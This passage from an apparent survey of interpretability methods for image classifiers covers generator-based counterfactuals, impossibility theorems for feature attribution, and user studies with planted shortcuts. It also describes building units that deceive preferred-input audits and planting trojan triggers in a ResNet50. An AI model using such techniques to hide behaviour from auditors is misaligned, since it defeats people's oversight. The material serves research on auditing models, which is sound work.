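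Matching alone would also copy irrelevant background, such as the grass behind an animal when the unit responds to the animal's ears. So for hidden units, VITAL weights each activation by its attribution, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit under study. The images look cleaner than MACO's, but they depend on the choice of references and the accuracy of the attribution. If every reference contained both b and c, an image made for Q could show both, just as one made for P would.

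## Using generators to make controlled changes to images

A generator can also alter an existing photograph. An encoder, a network that reverses the generator, finds a latent code from which the generator can redraw the photograph. The experimenter then changes the code slightly, generates a new image and records the classifier's score for it. If the only change in the image is that a cat's pupils are wider, and the "cat" score falls, the pupils matter to the classifier. Unlike a grey square, which can only hide parts of a photograph, a generator can change sizes, shapes and colours while keeping the image close to a real photograph.

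### The nearest image with a different answer

Changes to pixels that are too faint for a person to see can change a classifier's answer. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, objected that these altered images, known as adversarial examples, are ones a classifier is unlikely to meet in use, so they give little insight into its ordinary decisions. They searched among latent codes instead. If f is the classifier, G the generator and E the encoder, their method looks for the code z that

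minimises ‖z − E(x)‖, subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

The search draws 5,000 random codes close to the code of the original image x. If none of them changes the classifier's prediction, it widens the range by 0.01 and draws again. It needs only the classifier's predictions, so it also works on closed systems and on models without gradients.

Dimming the vertical stroke of a handwritten 5 was enough to make one network read it as a 3. On average, the search had to move the code by 1.61 to fool this network, which was 98.7% accurate, but by only 1.24 to fool a random forest that was 90.5% accurate. This relation between accuracy and distance held across 80 classifiers, so Zhao and colleagues suggested using the distance to compare classifiers when no labelled data is available. They also applied the method to sentences, and in October 2017 found that Google Translate left out "eating" when translating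 "People sitting in a living room eating" into German.

The method assumes that a small move leaves the correct answer unchanged, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledged is not always true. They edited one image to make a classifier of churches and towers answer "tower", and the edit turned a tree into a tower, so the new answer is arguably right. Such an image still shows what the classifier responds to, but a changed answer is evidence of a mistake only if a person confirms that the correct answer has not changed.

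### Raising and lowering a score in steps

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, trained a generator that takes the desired score as an input. A user can raise the "smiling" score of a face in steps and watch what changes. Training enforces three requirements:

- Realism: a discriminator should be unable to tell the new image from a real one.
- Agreement with the classifier: if the user asks for a change of δ, the classifier's score for the new image should be close to f(x) + δ.
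- Consistency: a change of zero should return the original image, and reversing a change should restore it.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures realism by comparing the statistics of a network's activations on two sets of images. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. The smile edits had an FID of 35.8, compared with 106.3 for an earlier method whose generator produced blurry images. A face-recognition network matched 85.3% of the edited faces to the original person. When people saw two versions of a face from opposite ends of the age scale, they identified the younger one 94% of the time.

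Singla and colleagues' generator learns from the classifier's gradient and must be retrained to explain a different class. It also shows all the changes together. If a face gets smoother skin and darker hair and loses its glasses as its "young" score rises, a user cannot tell from the sequence of images which of these changes the classifier relies on.

### StylEx: one attribute at a time

*Explaining in Style* (2021) describes StylEx, which researchers at Google designed to separate such changes. StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN in which a long list of numbers, called style coordinates, controls the layers. A single coordinate often controls one visible property, such as whether a mouth is open. But an ordinary StyleGAN2 is trained without the classifier being studied, so it may never learn to draw the details that classifier uses.

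StylEx therefore trains the generator, encoder and discriminator together while the classifier stays fixed. The total loss is

adversarial loss + smoothness penalty + reconstruction loss + classifier loss.

The reconstruction loss compares the original image x with the redrawn image x′ by their pixels, how similar they look, and their latent codes. The classifier loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's probabilities for x′ and for x, which is zero only when the two agree. The generator also takes the classifier's output for x as input.

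A search called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that affect a chosen class:

1. Collect images that the classifier does not assign to the class.
2. In every image, shift each coordinate up and then down, and record how much the class's score changes.
3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Set aside the images whose score rose by more than a threshold, and repeat with the rest until no images remain or the list is long enough.

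The table shows how many of 1,000 images changed class when the program altered at most ten of the selected coordinates.

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

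Including the classifier in the generator's training made little difference for faces but a large one for leaves and retinas, where the classes differ in small details. Without the classifier, the retina generator produced only healthy eyes. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that it took changes to 40 coordinates to flip the classifier's answer for 94% of the images.

Participants watched two animations of one attribute, then picked which of two more animations showed the same attribute. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 65% to 91% for coordinates that an earlier method had selected from an ordinary StyleGAN2. Other participants described each change in one to four words, and all of them used the word "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier.

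People could recognise the attributes, and the attributes affected the classifier, but the list may still be incomplete. Two toy models, P = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.6bc and Q = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.6max(b, c), illustrate this. In both, each input has its own coordinate, all combinations are equally common, and a score above 0.5 counts as positive. For P, AttFind selects b and then c, because each one flips the images that already contain the other. For Q, adding b flips every negative image, so the search stops without listing c, which would have worked equally well.

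### Switching a generator's units off and on

These methods use the generator as a drawing tool, and how far one can trust the drawings depends on how it makes them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, investigated this by changing units inside generators of indoor and outdoor scenes. Each of these units operates at every position of a coarse grid, so its activations form a small map of the image. A segmentation network, which labels every pixel with an object, shows where the objects are. The match between a unit and an object is

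overlap = (area where the unit is active and the object appears) / (area where at least one of these is true).

One unit in a dining-room generator had an overlap of 0.34 with tables, which varied widely in colour, material and angle. The automatic labels are sometimes wrong or missing. The program labelled one unit "ceiling" when people called it "sofa", and had no label for a unit that produced white bars along the top and bottom of the picture.

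Overlap does not show that a unit causes the object to appear, so Bau and colleagues forced sets of units to zero or to a fixed high value. They defined the causal effect as the amount of the object in the image with the units on, minus the amount with them off. To find the most effective set, they gave every unit a strength between 0 and 1 and adjusted the strengths by gradient descent, with a penalty to keep the set small.

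Switching off 20 of the 512 units in one layer of a conference-room generator removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports that turning off 20 tree units in a church generator removed 53.3% of the tree pixels over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had hidden them.

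Some units mainly produced visual flaws. A person could find 20 of them in about ten minutes by looking at the images that activated each unit most. Switching them off lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units changed it only to 43.17.

Whether an object could be added depended on the surroundings. When Bau and colleagues turned on 20 door units at a position on a building, a door usually appeared, in a size and style that suited the building. Doors were easiest to add where there was already a window. In the sky or on a tree, the same units produced no door, so later layers must suppress objects that don't fit. This keeps edited images realistic, but it also means this generator can't be used to test how a classifier would respond to a door in an unusual place.

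### Switching a classifier's units off

In the 2020 work, Bau and colleagues applied the same method to a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One unit responded to aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes such as "runway" and "hangar". The researchers then switched off units in one late layer and measured how well the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

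| Units switched off, out of 512 | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% |

The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off the top 20 only lowered the network's accuracy over all scenes from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern was similar for the other classes. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on different ones, so the selection did not inflate the result. However, some of the damage could come from unfamiliar activations, as with greyed-out photographs.

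They also examined an adversarial example, a ski-resort photograph with invisible changes that made the network classify it as a bedroom. The changes reduced the activity of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and increased the activity of those for beds, heads and sofas. A unit that normally detects beds can therefore be active when the photograph contains no bed, which is a reason to check the unit's role on unaltered photographs.

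### What the generator leaves out

A generator can produce convincing images and still omit whole kinds of object. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) counted the pixels of each object in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones. Their church generator produced too few people, cars and fences. They summarised such differences in one number, calculated like the FID but from these counts. For bedroom images, this number was 428.4 for an early GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, compared with 5.57 between two samples of real photographs.

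To see what happened to the missing objects, the researchers had generators redraw real photographs. Finding a latent code that reproduces a photograph is hard, so a poor copy could be the encoder's fault. They therefore searched for the activations of a middle layer instead. The later layers can draw everything that the whole generator can, so if they cannot reproduce an object, neither can the generator. The search recovered generated images with an accuracy above 99%, so large errors on real photographs pointed to the generator. It left out the missing people and fences, as if they had never been in the scene, rather than drawing them badly. A bedroom generator redrew a dining table with a white cloth as a bed.

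These omissions limit what a probe can find. If a classifier recognises churches partly by the cars parked outside, but the generator rarely produces cars, moving the latent code will not reveal that dependence. The search will return other attributes, and nothing in the result will show that cars were never tested. Generators can also lose fine detail. Singla and colleagues found that theirs preserved the size and shape of lungs in x-rays but not the shape of the collarbones.

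Comparing the classifier's scores for the original and the redrawn photograph gives a partial check. If the scores differ, the generator has lost or altered something the classifier uses. StylEx's classifier loss penalises this difference, which helps explain its improvement on retinas. But the scores can be equal even when something is missing. If the generator loses c from an image that contains both b and c, Q's score does not change, because b is still there.

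### When one move changes several things

Attributes are entangled when a single change to the latent code alters several of them together. Singla and colleagues produced entanglement deliberately by training a smile classifier on photographs in which everyone who smiled was a man. When their method lowered this classifier's "smiling" score, 35% of the faces also changed gender, according to a separate gender classifier. For a smile classifier trained on balanced data, the figure was 8%.

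The comparison suggests that the first classifier had learned to associate smiling with men. Without the second classifier, the evidence would have been much weaker, because the generator itself may have linked the two attributes, as with the beaks and feathers in the previous section. Singla and colleagues point out that an auditor would not normally have an unbiased classifier for comparison. People also tended to miss the bias. They chose "smile and gender" over "smile" only 12.5% of the time when asked what was changing in the biased classifier's images.

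Entanglement can completely hide the difference between P and Q. If a generator always produces b and c together, adding them raises the score from 0.1 to 0.7 in both models.

### From GANs to diffusion models

Diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in stages, have replaced GANs in much of this work because their images are more realistic. To create a counterfactual image, a program adds some noise to a photograph and then removes it, using the classifier's gradient at each step to steer the result toward another class. The noise erases enough detail for the image to change, and the diffusion model fills in new detail that looks natural.

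The classifier learned from clean images, so the noisy images produced along the way are difficult for it to score. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier methods dealt with this. The first, DiME, was slow because it completed the whole cleaning process at every step to give the classifier a clean image. FastDiME was faster because it estimated the clean image in one step, but this could give misleading gradients.

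A third method, ACE (*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, 2023), starts from an adversarial attack. It passes each altered image through a diffusion model before the classifier scores it. This removes faint noise, so the attack can succeed only through changes that the diffusion model leaves in place, such as an added smile. ACE then restricts the edit to the areas that changed most.

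These three methods need the classifier's gradient, but others work without it. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, used only images and the classifier's predictions to teach the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion a new word for each class. Replacing one class's word with another's then produces the counterfactual image. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) queries the classifier about variations of a single image to find a direction in latent space that changes its predictions across a whole dataset. This direction describes the classifier in general, although it may combine several attributes.

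Zeng and colleagues' method, FiRe, adds noise once and keeps it at the same level throughout. At each step, a separate model predicts the clean image directly, and FiRe uses the classifier's gradient to find and edit the region that matters most. It stops once the target class is probable enough. FiRe generated 1,000 counterfactual images for a smile classifier in 6.37 minutes. It was about three times as fast as MaskDiME, the strongest recent competitor, with an eighth of the computation and a better FID.

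The edits are compact partly because FiRe keeps only the largest connected region of high gradients and restores the original image everywhere else. A compact edit is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses only one part of the image. Suppose b and c are signs that belong in opposite corners, and an image has neither. FiRe could probably flip Q by adding one of them, but it would struggle to flip P, which needs both.

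GANs are still used. *Looking in the mirror* argues that many methods with separate encoders or generators ignore the classifier's boundaries between classes. Its method moves the classifier's activations for an image straight across the boundary to the mirror-image point on the other side, and a generator with an adversarial loss produces an image at each stage. At the boundary both classes are equally probable, and at the end their probabilities have swapped. An early version penalised any difference from the original image, and the generator learned to add invisible noise that changed the classifier's output. The final version instead keeps distances between images in proportion to distances between activations.

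### Comparing realism, validity and cost

Validity is the share of attempts in which the classifier's prediction changes, and methods can usually increase it by editing more heavily. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that heavier editing can make the images less realistic. When its baseline method had to change every prediction, a variant of the FID rose above 24, and some of the smiling faces had glowing teeth. The paper's own method, which edits through concepts, kept the FID variant low even at full strength.

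A table with one score per method can therefore be misleading. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which explains detectors of faked images, instead varies the strength of each method's edits and plots the effect on the classifier against the FID. At the same FID, the method with the larger effect is better. An FID near zero between originals and edits may mean that the method changed nothing, so the lowest value is not necessarily the best.

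FIDs from different papers also can't be safely compared. *CounterFlow* (2026) calculates them against images of a single class, which gives higher values than the usual comparison with a full test set. For handwritten digits, it also takes the activations from a different network, because the standard one was trained on photographs. Singla and colleagues' 35.8 from 2019 is therefore a poor baseline for measuring the field's progress. Both *CounterFlow* and *Counter-DECEIVR* use flow models, which are related to diffusion models but learn a more direct path from noise to image and can need fewer steps.

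Even an image that scores well on all three measures may change a network's answer only because of a quirk in that network's weights. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) therefore also measures the non-adversarial rate, to check that the changed answers do not come from attacks that work only on those weights.

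## Mathematical limits on what these methods reveal

Networks that behave very differently can share an explanation, as P and Q do, even when the explanation is calculated perfectly. More samples make a Shapley value estimate more precise, and better generators make counterfactual images more realistic, but neither removes this problem. Several theorems show how general it is and what one has to assume about a network to avoid it.

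### The same score for opposite behaviour

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed a little, for example whether a higher income would improve an applicant's credit score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular methods cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than guessing. Their theorem applies to every attribution method with two properties:

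- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a baseline, which is one or more reference inputs.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Lundberg and Lee call completeness "local accuracy". SHAP has both properties when it draws missing values independently. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, also has both for most models.

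The theorem treats the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user has two descriptions of the model near an input, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", and chooses between them by applying some rule to the attribution. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the description. Whatever the rule,

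specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets ½ + ½ = 1, so the attribution offers no guaranteed improvement.

A model f that uses only income shows why. Let the baseline be a single applicant with no income. Completeness then requires the score for income to be f(actual income) − f(0). A score of 0.4 is possible whether f is rising or falling around the applicant's actual income, because the score depends on only two points of the curve. Changing f(0) can also give income any score, without changing the model anywhere near the applicant. The baseline therefore makes the score depend on the model's behaviour far from the inputs the user is asking about. Averaging over baselines from the training data doesn't help, because the same argument works if even one record lies outside the neighbourhood of those inputs.

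The proof also needs a class of models rich enough to include ones that behave as described near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks meet this condition if they are large enough. Linear models don't, because their behavior near the input determines their behavior everywhere.

P and Q illustrate this on a small scale. Removing b alone from the full input lowers the score by 0.6 in P and doesn't change it in Q, but b has a Shapley value of 0.3 in both. Suppose a rule uses only that value to decide whether removing b changes the score, and answers "yes" with probability p. It is right about P with probability p and about Q with probability 1 − p, which add up to 1 for any p. Drawing missing values from the data gives b different Shapley values in P and Q, as shown earlier, but in a rich class of models other pairs will then share a value.

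A score of zero can also mislead, because a feature's effects can cancel out. For example, a model might output 1 when exactly one of b and c is present, and 0 otherwise. When both are present, each has a Shapley value of zero, yet removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

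Because worst cases may be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also considered a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the attribution at x = 1 differed in sign from the slope more than a quarter of the time.

### Asking the model directly

In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight public datasets, five tabular and three image. They asked whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering the input would, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. They found the true answers by varying the input by up to 10% of its range and running the network.

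SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that uses noisy copies of the input instead of masks did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests were about single pixels, which few users care about, so they are weak evidence about attributions for whole patches.

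For small enough changes to an input, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to that input. Complete and linear methods can fail even for such small changes, because they depend on a baseline that gets no closer as the neighbourhood shrinks.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task exactly and then querying the model for it. Someone who wants to know what P or Q does when a smudge hides c can remove c and run the model once. Questions about a whole neighbourhood take more runs, and a guarantee requires a known limit on how steeply the output can change. With such a limit, a response cannot be confined to an arbitrarily narrow spike, so random queries will eventually find it. In one of their examples, which tests whether ten watermark pixels affect the output, about 20,000 runs would detect an effect of the specified size more than 90% of the time, with no false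 alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so direct querying works best for questions about few inputs.

### Rankings that change with retraining

Some users only want to know which inputs matter most. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

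- Faithful: if a model's attribution for input j is higher than for input k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order.

"Complete" here means something different from "completeness", the property that scores add up. Caraker and colleagues misdescribe the earlier theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when SHAP has both. "Faithful" means only that the ranking agrees with the model's attributions, which may be misleading.

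The theorem assumes that for any two correlated inputs j and k, training can produce one model that scores j higher and another that scores k higher. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say j above k. Stability means that the same order applies to both models. But the second model scores k higher, so a faithful ranking must place k above j, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

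The assumption is plausible whenever two inputs are interchangeable, because swapping their roles in a trained model gives another model with the same expected error and the opposite ranking. The inputs u and w from earlier, which always have the same value, are the extreme case. Independent draws give opposite rankings for a model that outputs u and one that outputs w, while conditional sampling avoids the conflict by giving both inputs equal credit. Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional sampling generally doesn't avoid it when the correlation is imperfect and the two inputs have equal causal effects. It is unclear how different the effects must be for a stable ranking, because two of their experiments at a correlation of 0.9 gave conflicting results. For the same difference in effects, the order changed between models 48% of the time in one and never in the other.

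They also measured how often rankings change in practice, using a dataset of 30 measurements of breast tumours. They retrained models with different random seeds and called a pair of inputs unstable if its order differed in more than 10% of comparisons.

| Source of variation | Unstable pairs, out of 435 |
|---|---|
| Retraining boosted decision trees, with a new test set each time | 162 |
| Retraining boosted decision trees, with one fixed test set | 102 |
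| Retraining small neural networks | 380 |
| Recalculating Shapley values for one neural network | 47 |

The last row shows that sampling error in the Shapley values explains only a small part of the instability of neural networks. But correlation alone is not enough to cause instability. In a set of real loan records, the inputs in three correlated pairs kept the same order in every model, because one input in each pair was clearly more important.

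Such changes can affect the reasons people receive for a decision. In a simulated lending system with five correlated income measures, the main reason given to 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

Caraker and colleagues propose getting around this limit by averaging the attributions of many models. Interchangeable inputs then have the same expected score, so they tie and the ranking is no longer complete. With a finite number of models, the averages still differ slightly, so the method treats a pair as tied when the difference is too small to be statistically reliable.

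Averaging can require many models to produce a stable order. For two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98, the order still changed 29.8% of the time with averages of 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report no changes with averages of 50, but they had only 50 models, so there was only one such average unless they sampled with replacement. Reducing the rate to 5% for this pair would take about 120 models, according to their formula.

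The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which is useful to a scientist looking for important variables. But an applicant rejected by a bank's model needs to know what that particular model did, and a ranking can be correct for that model even if it would change after retraining.

### What a unit's extremes leave open

*Don't trust your eyes* examines whether knowing the input that activates a unit most is enough to predict the unit's activation for other inputs. Its theorems assume that the search for this input works perfectly, and that the user also knows the input that activates the unit least and the activation values for both inputs.

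A user who guesses halfway between a unit's minimum and maximum activation is wrong by at most half the range. The theorems show that for neural networks in general, no other strategy guarantees a smaller error. For example, suppose two units each take one input and have an activation of 0 at input 0 and 1 at input 1. The first stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then rises to 1. The second rises to 1 by input 0.5 and stays there. At input 0.5 their activations are 0 and 1, so any single guess is wrong by at least 0.5, half the range, for one of them.

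Both of these units are monotone, so guaranteeing monotonicity does not solve the problem. P and Q are also monotone and have the same extremes, but their outputs differ by 0.6 when only b is present. The table shows which assumptions let a user tell whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

| What the user knows about the unit | Do the extremes settle it? |
|---|---|
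| It is part of a neural network | No |
| It is monotone | No |
| It is convex, so its slope never decreases along any line | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | Only if the limit is small |
| It is linear in several inputs | Not in general |
| It is linear in one input | Yes, exactly |

The extreme outputs of a model that is linear in several inputs don't determine its intermediate outputs, because different weights can produce the same extremes. The models 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.3c and 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.1b + 0.1c both range from 0.1 to 0.9, but when only a is present, the first outputs 0.3 and the second outputs 0.7.

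These are again worst-case results. In earlier experiments, people who saw synthesised images did better than chance at picking which of two photographs strongly excited a unit. The theorems don't rule out success with particular units, but users can't tell from them in advance which units those are. How often training produces misleading units is an open question.

### Different routes to the same unit

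The researchers also built misleading units deliberately. They trained a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images produced during a search for a preferred input. They then combined it with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts:

max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k),

where k is larger than any activation of D or F. For photographs, E is 1, so the first term is zero and the result equals F. During a search, E is 0 and the result equals D. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs but has a doughnut as its preferred input. Disguising every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An auditor who relies on preferred inputs must therefore trust whoever supplied the network.

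The researchers looked for a similar split in an ordinary network by comparing how Inception-V1 processes photographs and synthesised images of the same class. They calculated the rank correlation between the activations in each layer, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthesised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where their activations resembled those for photographs of their own class no more than those for photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

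Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain this. In all but the last few layers, photographs of objects outside the network's 1,000 classes resembled other photographs of the same kind much more than the synthesised images resembled photographs.

This is good evidence that an image can excite a class unit strongly without showing how photographs usually excite it. But the test covered only ten classes and one method, which uses no generator. Images from a GAN might score higher, and VITAL's probably would, because VITAL adjusts its images to match the activations of real photographs in several layers. Even an image with a high score could mislead, for example if it shows cows on grass but the unit responds to the grass. The researchers recommend using such images to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

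### Guarantees that constraints restore

A designer can rule out some of the troublesome models before training. For example, constraining a model to be monotone in a feature fixes the direction of that feature's effect without any need for attribution, but it doesn't fix the effect's size.

The constraint also makes a Shapley value of zero meaningful. Suppose removing an input replaces it with a lower value, and the model's output never falls as that input rises. Adding the input then never lowers the score, so no term in the Shapley formula can be negative, and terms cannot cancel as they do in the "exactly one of b and c" model. If the exact value is zero, every term must be zero, so the input made no difference whichever other inputs were present.

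An additive constraint makes the scores unnecessary, because the model's curves already show each feature's effect. It does not make the scores reliable, since Bilodeau and colleagues use additive models in their proof. If the curves are straight lines, however, the scores are informative, because each score is the slope multiplied by the feature's distance from its baseline average.

For preferred inputs, the useful constraint is a limit on slopes, or how quickly a unit's activation can change as the input changes. Nolte and colleagues build such a limit into their networks. If the limit is only just high enough for the activation to rise from its minimum to its maximum, the activation must rise at a constant rate along the straight line between the two inputs, so it is known everywhere on that line. With a looser limit, it is less certain. Training for stability tends to reduce slopes,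 but *Don't trust your eyes* shows that units in a network trained this way can still be disguised.

Units that behave more linearly may be easier for people to understand. Across 84 units, people did better on those whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of a search (a rank correlation of 0.36). A second measure, based on the whole search, showed no relation, so there is only preliminary evidence that training networks to be more linear would make preferred inputs more informative.

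## Tests in which the right answer is known

To measure how often explanations mislead people in practice, which worst-case theorems do not show, researchers need a network whose reasons they already know. One way to get such a network is to build in a flaw. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a wolf-or-husky classifier on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

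Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. They then saw LIME's explanations for the same ten pictures and answered again.

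| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no group that simply looked at the pictures again, so some of the change may come from having more time to think. The task was also fairly easy. Both mistakes pointed to the snow, which nearly half of the students had already suspected, and snow is easy to recognise in a highlighted patch.

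### Choosing between two text classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues' next study involved a flaw already present in 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of messages from online discussion groups. In the messages about Christianity and atheism, the word "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. A classifier can use such words to score well without learning anything about religion.

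Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original messages and another on a version with many of these misleading words removed. They then tested both on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by the first column would choose the wrong classifier. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations of both classifiers side by side, with six words highlighted in each of six messages. They were good at picking the classifier that did better on web pages, and did best when LIME produced the explanations and a program chose messages whose explanations together covered the most important words.

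Other workers improved the worse classifier by marking words they thought should not matter. After three rounds of deleting those words and retraining, which took each chain of workers about 11 minutes, the classifier did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

This is good evidence that explanations can help non-experts recognize a real flaw in a model. The side-by-side comparison made the choice easier, though, because odd words stand out more next to sensible ones. Someone auditing a single model usually has no cleaned version to compare it with.

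### When nobody names the shortcut

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who don't know what kind of flaw to look for. They planted three shortcuts in training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In a set of hand x-rays, for example, they added the tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty.

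To test whether a model had learned a shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model flawed if more than 85% of these images switched to the shortcut's class, and sound if fewer than 10% switched with every shortcut.

In their user study, 200 people rated a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely would not recommend using it) to 5 (definitely would). A randomly chosen group received a warning about possible shortcuts. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds. The first was a heat map from SmoothGrad. The second came from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept the user defines with example pictures. The third was a list of the training images that had most influenced the classifier's answer. The table gives the median ratings.

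| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The flawed model's median rating fell below the midpoint only among people who had both a warning and TCAV. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its rating from 4 to 3, so they conveyed some information, but not enough to make people reject the model. The influential training images lowered the ratings of both sound and flawed models.

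TCAV probably benefited most from the warning because it tests concepts that the user names. A user who doesn't suspect a tag will test only medical concepts or features of dogs. In a separate analysis of the x-ray models, TCAV's scores for ordinary concepts did not differ detectably between flawed and sound models.

Adebayo and colleagues also measured how closely heat maps matched an ideal map that marks only the tag. They used a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Every test image contained the tag, but only the flawed model used it.

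| Method | Hand x-rays, flawed model | Hand x-rays, sound model | Dogs, flawed model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The scores in the first and third columns are less encouraging when compared with those in the other two. On dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better for the model that ignored the tag. Large blank areas probably raise all these scores, since both maps have them, but a user who sees the tag highlighted still cannot safely conclude that the model relies on it. For the blurred background, the heat maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

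*Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It also proposes a score for comparing explanations of different kinds.

The husky study seems to contradict the dog-breed user study, because nobody had told the students about the snow either. But the students had to say how the classifier distinguished the animals, which encouraged them to look for a pattern, while the dog-breed participants had to say whether they would recommend a model. The husky study also used a different explanation method and had no control group.

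### Hidden triggers in an image classifier

A trojan is a planted association between a trigger, such as a small sticker, and a wrong answer. It gives a harder test than a shortcut because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so accuracy on them can look normal. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet by altering or relabelling about one in 3,000 or one in 1,500 training images for each trojan. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

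| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | A smiley makes the answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style of the whole picture | Jaguar-like texture makes the answer "vizsla", a dog breed | 82% to 100% |
| Object that occurs naturally | A fork makes the answer "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

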